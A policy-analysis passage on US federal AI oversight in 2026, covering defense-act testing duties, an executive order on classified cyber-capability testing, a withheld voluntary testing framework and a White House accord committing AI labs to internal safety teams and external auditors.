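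In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also required the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them, including commercial models for classified work. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are in a statute, but it might be able to waive tests that the department adds on its own authority.

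President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to strengthen federal systems against AI-enabled threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Developers who take part may have to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before releasing them to selected partners, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains.

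The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. This differs considerably from CNAS's proposal to put CAISI in charge of AI risks across the government. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

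The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after the agent break-ins became public, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials declined to produce key documents even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

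Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them. That reason applies much less to the rules on who takes part and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Because it focuses on hacking, the framework measures a model's abilities more than the goals it has learned, which is also the weakness in the primer's third recommendation.

The White House's accord with AI companies comes closer to addressing the primer's concern about safety cultures. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

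Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

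An internal team and a board committee could help warnings reach people with the authority to act on them, which did not happen at OpenAI in the early summer. But each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release its next model before the auditor had examined anything.
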